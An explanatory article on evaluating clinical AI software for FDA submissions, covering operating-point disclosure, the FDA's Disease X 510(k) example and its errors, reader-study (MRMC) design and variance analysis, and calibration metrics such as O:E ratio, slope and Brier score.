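The labeling should give the performance at each operating point, including for subgroups, and explain when each setting is appropriate and how users can see which one is active. A radiologist might work at two hospitals, one with Annalise Enterprise's pneumothorax threshold at 0.200 and the other at 0.400. The software misses about 3% of collapsed lungs at the first and about 9% at the second, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence against a collapsed lung at the second.

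The Annalise Enterprise summary is a good model for part of this. It reports sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals at three to five operating points for each of five findings, from 3,252 cases at four US hospital network sites. A hospital can see, for example, that raising the threshold for spinal compression fractures from 0.460 to 0.500 lowers sensitivity from 93.4% to 92.6% and raises specificity from 85.8% to 90.9%. The summary doesn't break these results down by subgroup. Its ending also refers to effective triage of "non-contrast brain CT studies", apparently text left over from another product's file.

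Hospitals need the sensitivity and specificity of each setting as well as its name, because settings with different names can differ little. Innolitics, a site that republishes FDA clearance documents with its own overviews, lists settings called "Sensitivity Biased" and "Balanced" for a2z-Unified-Triage, which flags findings on abdominal CT scans. For three of the seven findings, including acute pancreatitis, sensitivity and specificity are the same at both settings.

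### The FDA's "Disease X" example

The FDA's draft includes a complete 510(k) summary for a fictitious product, which sponsors are likely to copy. The software analyzes a 10-second ECG and reports that Disease X is present or unlikely, or that the recording is too poor to use. Disease X means a wall of the heart's left ventricle at least 15 mm thick on an ultrasound scan. The validation study covers 25,000 patients from five US health systems:

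| | Disease X present | Disease X absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 |
| Software negative | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The summary's accuracy figures all follow from these counts:

- **Sensitivity:** 4,200 ÷ 5,000 = 84%
- **Specificity:** 16,600 ÷ 20,000 = 83%
- **PPV:** 4,200 ÷ 7,600 = 55.3%
- **NPV:** 16,600 ÷ 17,400 = 95.4%
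- **Positive likelihood ratio:** 0.84 ÷ 0.17 = 4.9
- **Negative likelihood ratio:** 0.16 ÷ 0.83 = 0.19
- **Number needed to predict:** 1 ÷ (0.553 + 0.954 − 1) = 1.97

The likelihood ratios multiply the odds of disease before the test, which are 0.25 because 5,000 patients have Disease X and 20,000 don't. A positive result multiplies these odds by 4.9 to give 1.24, which is a probability of 55%. A negative result multiplies the original odds by 0.19, which lowers the probability to 4.6%.

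The study has two primary endpoints, and the software must meet both. The lower confidence limit has to be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for PPV. The actual limits are 82.9% and 54.1%, so the software passes.

The summary then puts the results in plain language. If 200 of 1,000 patients have Disease X, the software identifies 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 of the other 800. That is 0.8 false positives for each true positive, compared with 4 if doctors treated every patient as positive. This is much easier to follow than a likelihood ratio, though a sponsor should add that the software misses 32 patients with the disease.

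The explanation of the number needed to predict is less successful. This number compares patients with positive results to those with negative results. Disease X is present in 55.3% of the first group and 4.6% of the second, a difference of about 51 percentage points, so two patients with positive results include, on average, one more case than two with negative results. According to the draft, finding one extra true positive requires assessing about two patients. A reader could take this to mean that screening two people finds one case, when it takes about six (1,000 ÷ 168). Most sponsors could leave this measure out.

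### The same software at a lower prevalence

The 55% PPV holds only where 20% of patients have Disease X. For any other prevalence, a sponsor can recalculate it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At 2% prevalence, the positive predictive value is 0.0168 ÷ (0.0168 + 0.1666), or about 9%. The table's figures apply only if sensitivity stays at 84% and specificity at 83%.

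| Prevalence | True positives per 1,000 | Missed cases per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 168 | 32 | 136 | 55.3% | 95.4% |
| 7% | 59 | 11 | 158 | 27.1% | 98.6% |
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 167 | 9.2% | 99.6% |

At 2% prevalence, there are about ten false positives for each true positive. The NPV rises to 99.6%, but a program that called everyone negative would already have an NPV of 98%.

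Prevalence could well be lower in real screening than in the study. Everyone in the study had an ultrasound scan within 30 days after the ECG, and doctors order most of these scans because they suspect a heart problem. The summary presents the software as useful where heart imaging may not be available, which probably means a broader group of patients. If prevalence in that group were below about 17%, the PPV would be below the study's 50% goal.

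PPV is therefore a poor primary endpoint for an enriched study. In a sample of 25,000 where 40% had Disease X, software with 84% sensitivity could meet the PPV goal with a specificity of only about 46%. Changing the mix of patients would be less helpful in meeting a specificity goal. A sponsor that wants a PPV endpoint should fix the prevalence in the analysis plan and justify it with outside data.

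### Errors and omissions in the example

The full Disease X appendix contains no AUC, ROC curve or calibration result, and it doesn't state the threshold. Leaving out calibration is reasonable because users see only a category, and the AUC is optional in labeling under the draft. The missing threshold matters more. In the draft, the FDA asks sponsors to explain thresholds in the software description, which the public doesn't see, so the sponsor can follow this advice without explaining in the public summary how it arrived at 84% sensitivity.

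The comparison with the predicate device contains an error that a sponsor shouldn't copy. It lists the new software's sensitivity as 87%, specificity as 83% and PPV as 56%, which are the results from the tuning evaluation data. The results in the validation study were 84%, 83% and 55%.

| | Predicate | New software in the comparison table | New software in the validation study |
|---|---|---|---|
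| Sensitivity | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| Specificity | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| PPV | 53% | 56% | 55% |

With the correct figures, the advantage in sensitivity shrinks from five percentage points to two. The summary concludes that the new software performs better without showing that both products analyzed the same patients, which the draft recommends elsewhere.

Other details also need correcting. The training data came from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the validation sites are labeled A to E. If the letters refer to the same places, about 41% of the validation patients came from hospitals that also supplied training data. The draft itself tells sponsors to identify sites uniquely and consistently. The results table gives the total number of patients as 2,500 instead of 25,000 and garbles the confidence interval for the PPV.

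The results by race don't fit the overall result either. For the PPV to average 55.3%, white patients, who make up about three-quarters of the sample, would have to account for less than a third of the positive results. Sponsors should check that the subgroup counts in their own tables add up to the total.

The subgroup tables contain placeholders for confidence intervals, and the FDA tells sponsors to replace them with real values. The intervals matter most for small groups such as Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people. At the overall prevalence, only about 15 of them would have Disease X.

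The example's layout is still useful. It gives the full table of counts, reports results by hospital and ECG machine, and explains the errors per 1,000 patients. A sponsor could keep that layout, add the threshold and how it was chosen, and take every performance claim from the validation study.

### HALO, a stroke triage device

HALO checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for blockages of large arteries and notifies a specialist if it detects a possible blockage. The FDA cleared this version in July 2021 under number K211788. The manufacturer's 510(k) summary, which Innolitics reproduces with the FDA's letter, describes a study of 427 patients from US stroke centers. Three neuroradiologists provided the reference standard.

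| Result | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 91.3% (86.6% to 94.8%) | About 9 in 100 patients with a blockage get no notification and depend on the usual reading |
| Specificity 85.9% (80.6% to 90.2%) | About 14 in 100 patients without one trigger a false notification |
| AUC 0.97, no interval | The software ranks patients well across all thresholds, but this doesn't show whether the chosen threshold is a good one |
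| Median notification time 4 min 29 s (3:47 to 7:12) | The software is fast, but this doesn't measure how soon a specialist looks at the scan |

The reviewers also had to decide whether the new version was substantially equivalent to the old one. The summary states that accuracy and notification time are equivalent but doesn't give the earlier version's figures. The only change was that HALO could now process images from Philips scanners as well as GE scanners, yet the summary doesn't give separate results for Philips. The FDA may have seen those results in the full submission, but they aren't available to hospitals with Philips scanners in the public document.

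The summary doesn't report the number of patients with a blockage or the PPV either. The percentages and their intervals are consistent with 207 patients with a blockage, of whom HALO correctly flagged 189, and 220 without one, of whom it wrongly flagged 31. That gives a PPV of about 86% in a group where nearly half the patients had a blockage. In an emergency department where 10% do, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 42%, so most notifications would be false. A common approximation for groups of this size gives roughly 0.95 to 0.99 for the missing AUC interval.

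### Whether triage software needs an AUC of 0.95

The FDA uses three-letter product codes to group similar devices within a regulation. The codes for triage software under 21 CFR 892.2080 include QFM, for prioritizing scans with lesions, and QAS, for triage and notification. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), says that devices under both codes have established high sensitivity and specificity "with 95% AUC".

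The FDA's database supports this for only one of the codes. The QFM entry in FDA's *Product Classification* describes effective triage as based on "high sensitivity and specificity >95% AUC", while the QAS entry has no AUC figure. HALO is a QAS device, so it didn't need its AUC of 0.97 to match its code's description. Neither entry is a special control, and the regulation doesn't set a minimum AUC, but a sponsor of QFM software should still expect reviewers to look for an AUC above 0.95.

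Recent clearances fit this reading. Annalise Enterprise has four findings under QFM, with AUCs from 0.972 to 0.989. For a2z-Unified-Triage, Innolitics's overview lists the criteria as an AUC above 0.95 for the QFM findings and sensitivity and specificity above 80% for the QAS findings. The overview misstates what the two codes mean, so it is weaker evidence than the FDA's entries.

The QFM entry also doesn't specify whether the estimate or its lower confidence limit has to exceed 0.95. The lower limit exceeds 0.95 for every QFM finding in both products, and the lowest is 0.960. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that BriefCase, another program that flags collapsed lungs, had an AUC of 0.969 with a lower limit of 0.954 in 619 cases. A sponsor would be safer planning its sample size around the lower limit, or asking the FDA before the study begins.

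An excellent AUC does not determine which threshold to use. For acute pancreatitis, a2z-Unified-Triage has an AUC of 0.994. Its most sensitive setting detects 98.0% of cases with a specificity of 87.8%, and its most specific one detects 92.9% with a specificity of 99.8%. If 5% of patients had pancreatitis, the first setting would cause about 116 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The second would cause about 2 but would miss between two and three more cases.

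## Testing clinicians with and without the software

Much decision-support software gives its result to a clinician who makes the decision, so its effect on patients depends on how the clinician uses it as well as on the algorithm. Suppose a cardiologist reads ECGs from 100 patients with a weakened heart and recognizes the problem in 70. The ECG tool flags 86, including 20 of the 30 that the cardiologist missed. If the cardiologist accepts half of those 20 flags, the two together detect 80 patients, fewer than the tool alone. The tool also misses 4 patients whom the cardiologist recognized. If the cardiologist defers to the tool on those 4, the total drops to 76.

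The tool's standalone sensitivity is 86% throughout, so a standalone test would miss these losses. A reader study can reveal them because it compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the software.

### When the FDA looks for a reader study

The FDA's 2025 draft describes software ranging from nearly autonomous systems to aids that leave the decision to a specific user. Standalone accuracy may be the main evidence for some devices. Others need evidence of how the clinician and the software perform together, either alone or in addition to standalone accuracy. For AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the FDA says reader studies are typically the primary evaluation.

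The special controls for detection and diagnosis software already require evidence that readers perform better when they use it. Section 892.2090 calls for standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies only "as applicable", but a sponsor would find it hard to show this improvement without a reader study.

The FDA's most detailed advice on these studies is in its 2022 guidance on detection software. The guidance doesn't cover devices under 892.2090, but the FDA's 2025 draft cites it when discussing AI for medical imaging more widely. Sponsors have also used it outside its scope. For example, ScreenPoint Medical followed the 2012 version when it tested Transpara, a mammography product under 892.2090, according to the 510(k) summary in Innolitics' *Transpara*. A companion document, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*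 (2022), covers standalone testing of detection software and when a clinical study may be advisable.

Whether the ECG tool needs a reader study depends on how hospitals use it. If every positive result leads directly to an ultrasound scan, the tool's standalone accuracy is most of what matters. If a cardiologist sees the score next to the ECG and decides whom to scan, the maker should expect the FDA to ask how cardiologists perform with it.

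### Who reads which cases, and in what order

The usual design is a multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) study. In the fully crossed version, every clinician reads every case both with and without the software. In ScreenPoint's study, 14 radiologists read 240 mammography exams both ways, for a total of 6,720 readings. The FDA notes that this design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but the agency also accepts others. In a split-plot study, for example, each group of readers reads only its own block of cases, which requires more patients for the same precision but less work from each reader.

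The reading order should match the way clinicians will use the product. Some software is a "second reader", which clinicians consult only after reading the images themselves. A sequential design suits this use because the reader interprets a case and records the result, then sees the software's output and can revise the result. The two readings are close together, so the reader's judgment has little time to drift.

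The sequential design can also exaggerate the software's benefit. Readers get extra time with each case, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice. They may also be less careful the first time if they know they will see the software's output afterward. To discourage this, the FDA suggests withholding the output for a random fraction of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have recorded their unaided result. The selection should differ between readers, so that at least some readers see the output for each case.

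Other software shows its output from the start, and for this "concurrent" use the FDA suggests a crossover design:

| | First session | Second session, at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases (group A) | Without the software | With the software |
| The other half (group B) | With the software | Without the software |

If readers are more tired in one session, their performance drops equally with and without the software, so the effect cancels out. The drawback is more random variation, because a radiologist may judge the same scan differently a month later.

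The four-week gap is meant to keep readers from remembering the cases. A radiologist who remembers a tumor that the software marked would find it again without help, which would make the software's benefit look too small. The FDA says longer gaps may be advisable and asks for supporting data if a sponsor chooses a different gap.

The control arm is normally the same clinicians reading without the software. For a second-reader product, the sponsor could instead compare one clinician using the software with two clinicians, which is a harder test because a second person also catches missed cases. The sponsor could also compare the software directly with the predicate device. Both arms should use the same reading method and the same cases, or at least cases from the same population.

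The FDA also recommends randomizing readers, cases and reading conditions. One approach uses a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and column, so that no condition always comes first.

Before they start, readers need to learn what the software marks and practice using the rating scale on normal and abnormal cases that aren't in the test set. If the study has a special rule, such as forbidding readers to withdraw a suspicion after seeing the software's output, the sponsor should explain why that rule makes sense in practice. The clinicians who establish the reference standard should not be readers in the study. Recruiting all the readers from one clinic is also risky, because they may share habits that other users don't have.

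### Ratings for the curve, decisions for sensitivity and specificity

Readers give both a clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient for more tests, and a rating of suspicion, for example on a 7-point or 100-point scale. The FDA advises against deriving sensitivity and specificity from the ratings. One radiologist might recall every patient rated above 20, and another only those rated above 60. If the sponsor counted every rating above 50 as positive, it would misrepresent both radiologists' decisions.

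The FDA recommends sensitivity and specificity as a secondary endpoint alongside a primary ROC measure, and results Innolitics reports for one imaging product show why. With the software, the readers' AUC rose by 0.048 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.066) and their sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points, but their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. In 1,000 patients of whom 50 were ill, this would mean about 7 more cases detected and 67 more false alarms. The higher AUC suggests that the software helped readers separate ill patients from healthy ones, but a hospital would also need to plan for the extra follow-up tests.

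Some studies use a clinical scale instead of a direct recall decision. The Transpara study set the readers' operating point using BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, and counted category 3 ("probably benign") or higher as positive. This cutoff is closer to practice than an arbitrary one on a 100-point scale, but it still assumes that every reader would act at the same category.

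### Why readers count as a sample too

The main result of an MRMC study is usually the change in AUC, averaged over the readers. For each reader, the sponsor subtracts the AUC without the software from the AUC with it. The average change would differ with other patients or other readers. Gallas explains that the analysis has to account for both kinds of variation if the result is to apply to clinicians and patients outside the study.

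In 1995, Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed a widely used model for this:

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ̂ᵢⱼ is the measured AUC of reader j in condition i (without or with the software). The other symbols are:

- μ, the overall average
- τᵢ, the effect of the condition, which is what the study is trying to measure
- Rⱼ, how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader
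- (τR)ᵢⱼ, how much the effect of the condition on reader j differs from its average effect
- εᵢⱼ, the error that comes from testing this particular set of patients, including the reader's own inconsistency

The errors are correlated, because a difficult set of patients lowers everyone's AUC. The model has three covariances for this: Cov₁ for the same reader in different conditions, Cov₂ for different readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different readers in different conditions. With J readers in a fully crossed study, the variance of the average gain is:

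(2 ÷ J) × [Var(τR) + Var(ε) − Cov₁ + (J − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Rⱼ cancels out because each reader serves as their own control. A study can therefore mix strong and weak readers without losing precision, as long as the software helps them about equally. If it helps some readers much more than others, Var(τR) is large and the estimate is less precise.

Suppose five radiologists take part in a study:

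| Reader | AUC without the software | AUC with the software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.87 | +0.09 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.85 | +0.03 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.86 | +0.03 |

Suppose also that Var(ε) − Cov₁ is 0.0003 and Cov₂ − Cov₃ is 0.00004. If the sponsor ignores the variation in gains between readers by setting Var(τR) to zero, the variance of the average gain is 0.4 × (0.0003 + 4 × 0.00004) = 0.000184, and the standard error is 0.014. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from 0.003 to 0.057 (p = 0.03), so the software appears to work.

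But the radiologists' gains range from −0.03 to +0.09, a wider spread than the choice of patients can explain. This spread implies a Var(τR) of about 0.00087. Including it raises the variance of the average gain to 0.00053 and the standard error to 0.023. With so few readers, the confidence interval also needs a multiplier of about 2.5 instead of 1.96, so it runs from −0.027 to 0.087 (p ≈ 0.25). The first analysis therefore supports a claim about these five radiologists only, and the study has too little evidence to predict whether radiologists in general would benefit.

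The same formula can help plan the next study. Doubling the number of patients would reduce the variance by about 17%, while doubling the number of readers would reduce it by about 42%, though both options require the same total number of readings. If the software helped all readers about equally, adding patients would reduce the variance more than adding readers. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) uses pilot results from a study of colposcopy (an examination of the cervix) to plan a larger trial. It compares ways to halve the variance, such as adding equal numbers of ill and healthy patients or adding patients from only one group.

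The FDA's own software, iMRMC, also treats readers and cases as random. It uses U-statistics, according to R Project's *iMRMC*, so it works directly with the comparisons between one ill and one healthy patient that make up the AUC, rather than starting from a model of each reader's AUC. It estimates the variance from how closely these comparisons agree when they share a reader, a patient or both. It can handle incomplete designs and missing readings, whereas the formula above assumes that every reader read every case. Statisticians have since extended the Obuchowski-Rockette method to split-plot studies too.

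Either method can be appropriate. The FDA recommends that sponsors identify the analysis software, validate it and give the version number where appropriate. R-universe's *Package 'iMRMC'* includes a function that simulates a reader study. A statistician could use this function to check the program against a known answer.

### A complete example: eyonis LCS

The FDA cleared eyonis LCS 1.1 (K251474), from the French company Median Technologies, on February 6, 2026. The software finds nodules on low-dose chest CT scans taken to screen for lung cancer and gives each nodule a malignancy score from 1 to 10. Radiologists see its report alongside the scan.

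The 510(k) summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter, describes a split-plot study with 16 US radiologists and 480 patients from the United States and Europe. The radiologists had 2 to 32 years of experience. For each patient, they recorded whether they would keep the normal annual screening visit or change the follow-up, and sensitivity and specificity are based on those decisions.

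| Measure | Without the software | With the software | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.8276 | 0.8434 | 0.0158 (0.0032 to 0.0288) |
| Sensitivity | 92.50% | 93.75% | 1.25 points (−1.52 to 4.02) |
| Specificity | 49.45% | 53.59% | 4.14 points (0.27 to 8.01) |

The study met its primary goal, an AUC gain significantly above zero (p = 0.0277), but the gain was small. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, one with cancer and one without, the radiologists would rank about 16 more pairs correctly with the software. Section 892.2090 requires an improvement but doesn't set a minimum size, so a sponsor should be ready to explain why its gain matters to patients.

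The clearest practical benefit was higher specificity. With the software, the radiologists would change follow-up unnecessarily for about 41 fewer of every 1,000 patients without cancer. They also agreed with one another more often about patient management, with kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rising from 0.35 to 0.49.

The sensitivity result is harder to interpret. Median concludes that sensitivity with the software was not inferior, but the summary doesn't give the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that would have been acceptable. The interval extends to a loss of 1.52 percentage points, so the result would pass with a margin of 2 points but fail with a margin of 1. A sponsor that wants to claim non-inferiority should set the margin before the study and publish it.

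The summary also doesn't report how many of the 480 patients had cancer. The percentages exactly fit 640 readings of patients with cancer and 1,280 of patients without it in each condition. Sixteen radiologists would produce those counts if each read one block of 120 patients, 40 of them with cancer. The full set would then contain 160 patients with cancer, and the study would have taken 3,840 readings across the two conditions instead of the 15,360 that a fully crossed design requires.

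Each radiologist read the same patients with and without the software in random order, but the summary doesn't give the time between the two readings, so an outside reader can't judge how much memory of the first reading affected the results.

In a separate standalone test on 1,147 patients, the software had an AUC of 0.904, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 80.3%. Its AUC was higher than that of the radiologists using it, but the two studies had different patients, so this doesn't show that the software is better than the radiologists. The radiologists' high sensitivity and low specificity suggest that they acted on much weaker suspicions than the software's threshold required.

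### Comparing the gains of different products

Readers of public summaries may be tempted to rank products by how much they improve the AUC. The figures below come from the eyonis and Transpara summaries and three other Innolitics pages: *MammoScreen 2.0*, *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* and an overview of RevealAI-Lung.

| Product | Images | AUC without | AUC with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevealAI-Lung | Chest CT | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.181 |
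| Synapse Lung Nodule AI | Chest CT | 0.768 | 0.835 | 0.067 |
| eyonis LCS | Chest CT | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.016 |
| MammoScreen 2.0 | 3D mammograms | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| MammoScreen 2.0 | 2D mammograms | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Transpara | 2D mammograms | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.020 |

RevealAI-Lung has by far the largest gain, but its readers started at 0.54, barely above chance, so they had much more room to improve than readers who started at 0.83. They had to distinguish malignant nodules from benign ones, whereas the eyonis readers also had to find the nodules and judge the whole patient. The gain also depends on how the sponsor selected the cases. To find out which product helps more, a study would need to test both with the same readers and cases.

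The summaries also differ in how much they disclose. Transpara's summary gives the interval for the gain (0.010 to 0.030) and the range across readers. Twelve of the 14 radiologists improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. Reading time hardly changed, at 146 seconds per case without the software and 149 with it. The published version of the study also reports that sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint Medical touts AI software study*.

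MammoScreen's summary describes two crossover studies, with 14 and 20 radiologists and 240 cases each, but gives no confidence intervals, sensitivity or specificity. The 2D study tested version 1.0 of the software, and the manufacturer, Therapixel, relied on standalone tests to show that version 2.0 was at least as good on 2D images. That seems reasonable for a modest update, but standalone tests don't show that radiologists respond to the new version in the same way.

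### Whether laboratory results hold in practice

All of these reader studies took place outside normal patient care, and critics object that radiologists behave differently in a study. The FDA shares some of this concern. In its 2022 guidance, it warns about the effect of enrichment on readers and notes that readers know their decisions won't affect any patient.

In the eyonis study, for example, radiologists working without the software would have changed the follow-up for about half the patients without cancer. A screening program would struggle to handle that many unnecessary changes, so the figure is probably high partly because about a third of the patients in the test set had cancer. If radiologists raise far fewer false alarms in practice, the software will have fewer to prevent, and the gain of 4 percentage points in specificity could shrink.

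The strongest evidence for the objection comes from a study of older mammography software. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a significant increase in sensitivity. The study wasn't randomized, and the software predates modern machine learning, but regulators had already approved such products when the study was published.

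The evidence for newer software is more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of Transpara in about 106,000 women. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant.

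The Swedish trial's results point in the same direction as those of Transpara's reader study, but the trial tested a different use. The software marked suspicious areas and also determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial therefore doesn't measure how much the software helps a single radiologist who reads every mammogram, as in the US reader study. A prospective study in Germany used Transpara as an independent third reader and found more cancers, according to Applied Radiology's *Transpara Nets New FDA Clearance for Breast AI*. That article relays a company announcement and gives no figures, so it adds little evidence.

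The artificial setting of a reader study affects readers both with and without the software, so the difference in their accuracy is likely to be more reliable than either accuracy figure alone. A sponsor can reasonably use a well-designed study to claim that its software improves accuracy, but it shouldn't present the study's sensitivity and specificity as the results a hospital will get.

The FDA also accepts field tests, including randomized trials, but they can be impractical for rare conditions. If 5 in 1,000 women at screening have breast cancer, a field test would need about 20,000 women to include 100 cancers, the number in Transpara's reader study. A field test of the ECG tool would need about 1,400 patients to include 100 with a weakened heart, at a prevalence of 7%. Its maker could therefore more realistically test cardiologists during normal care, showing them the tool's score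 on a random half of the patients' ECGs.

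## Checking and reporting calibration

Suppose the maker of the ECG tool changes it to show cardiologists the probability of a weakened heart instead of a score. Hospitals then order an ultrasound for anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 patients, 70 have a weakened heart. The table compares an accurate version of the tool with one that halves every predicted risk and an overconfident one that estimates low risks as too low and the highest risks as too high.

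| Patients | With a weakened heart | Accurate version | Halved version | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 10 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 18 | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 65% |

All three versions rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve and AUC (0.79). But a hospital using the accurate version would scan 250 patients and find 50 of the 70 with a weakened heart. With the halved version, it would scan only 50 patients and find 20 of the 70. A reviewer couldn't distinguish these two versions from the ROC curve alone.

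The overconfident version leads to the same 250 scans as the accurate one, so its errors don't change who is scanned at this threshold. But a cardiologist who quoted its estimate to one of the 50 highest-risk patients would give the risk as 65%, when it is 40%.

### Measuring the error in the risks

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of patients who have the condition divided by the sum of all the predicted risks. The halved version predicts 35 cases and there are 70, so its ratio is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.5. A ratio above 1 means that the predicted risks are too low on average. Some papers report expected-to-observed (E:O) instead, so a submission should state which ratio it uses.

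The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The intercept is the value of a in this equation that makes the total predicted risk match the number of cases:

log-odds of actual risk = a + log-odds of predicted risk

A perfect model has an intercept of 0. For the halved version it is 0.80, which means multiplying each patient's odds by about 2.2.

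Neither measure detects a problem with the overconfident version. It predicts exactly 70 cases, because its errors in opposite directions cancel out. The calibration slope, b, does detect the problem:

log-odds of actual risk = c + b × log-odds of predicted risk

Statisticians estimate b and c with logistic regression, using each patient's outcome and predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, which often happens when a developer fits a complex model to too few patients. The overconfident version's slope is 0.60, with an interval of about 0.47 to 0.73.

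The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration. Van Calster and colleagues call it "proper" because, on average, no model can score better than the one that gives the correct probabilities.

| Measure | Ideal | Accurate version | Halved version | Overconfident version |
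|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The Brier score is hard to interpret by itself. It gets only slightly worse when the tool halves every risk, even though the hospital would miss 30 more patients. It also depends on prevalence. A program that gave everyone a 7% risk would score 0.065 here, and if only 1% of patients were ill, a program that gave everyone a 1% risk would score 0.010. A sponsor that reports the Brier score should put next to it the score from giving every patient a risk equal to the prevalence.

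### Calibration plots and the problem with bins

A calibration plot shows which predicted risks are too high or too low. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, recommends plotting predicted values on the horizontal axis and observed values on the vertical axis, with a smoothed, flexible curve through the individual patients' data. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The halved version's curve would lie entirely above the diagonal, while the overconfident version's would start above it and end well below it.

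The right-hand end of the calibration curve is usually the least certain, because few patients have high predicted risks. In the group of 50, for example, 20 patients (40%) had a weakened heart, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. A confidence band around the curve and a histogram of predicted risks beneath it show a reviewer where the data are sparse.

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. The O:E ratio and the intercept test mean calibration, and the slope and intercept together test weak calibration. The plot tests moderate calibration, which means, for example, that 12% of patients with a predicted risk of 12% have the condition. Strong calibration means that the predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics, which a sponsor can't realistically demonstrate. A moderately calibrated tool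 could still overestimate risk in men and underestimate it in women, so a sponsor should also check calibration in the main subgroups.

Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error instead. To calculate it, a developer sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of patients in its bin. If each row of the first table is a bin, the result is 3.5 percentage points for the halved version and 2.9 for the overconfident one.

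These figures depend on the choice of bins. With two bins, below and above 5%, the overconfident version's error falls to 2.5 points, and with a single bin it falls to zero. Many small bins can instead inflate the error. In a bin of 10 patients who each have a true risk of 12%, the observed rate can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so a model that correctly predicts 12% would still be off by about 8 points on average.

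The expected calibration error also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, and it gives little weight to small groups. The 25-point error for the 50 highest-risk patients adds only 1.25 points to the overconfident version's total. A program that gave every patient a risk of 7% would have an expected calibration error of zero.

The older Hosmer-Lemeshow test has similar weaknesses. It also groups patients by predicted risk and produces a p-value that doesn't show the size or direction of the error. It tends to pass poor models in small studies and fail good ones in very large studies. *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a systematic review from 2025, still recommends considering the test along with the calibration curve. A sponsor that submits a good calibration plot with the slope and the O:E ratio would gain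 little from adding the test.

### Correcting the risks for a new hospital

Recalibration changes the risks without retraining the model. If the error is mostly in the average, the developer can add the calibration intercept to every patient's log-odds. For the halved version, adding 0.80 turns the five risks into about 2%, 4%, 12%, 18% and 36%. The hospital would again scan the right 250 patients, although the highest risk would still be slightly too low.

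The overconfident version needs a new slope as well. Multiplying its log-odds by 0.60 and subtracting 0.73 gives predictions of 2.0%, 4.4%, 11.4%, 17.3% and 41.1%. Neither correction changes the AUC. But if the hospital still acts at a 10% threshold, different patients may fall above it, and the sponsor would have to report new sensitivity and specificity figures.

The developer has to test the corrected risks on patients it didn't use to calculate the correction. Otherwise, the intercept and slope will be perfect by construction. A small hospital may have too few cases to calculate a reliable correction. With 20 cases and a true O:E ratio of 1, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.65 to 1.5, so a correction based on those cases could make the predicted risks less accurate.

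If the new hospital differs only in prevalence, a developer can correct the risks without any local outcomes:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

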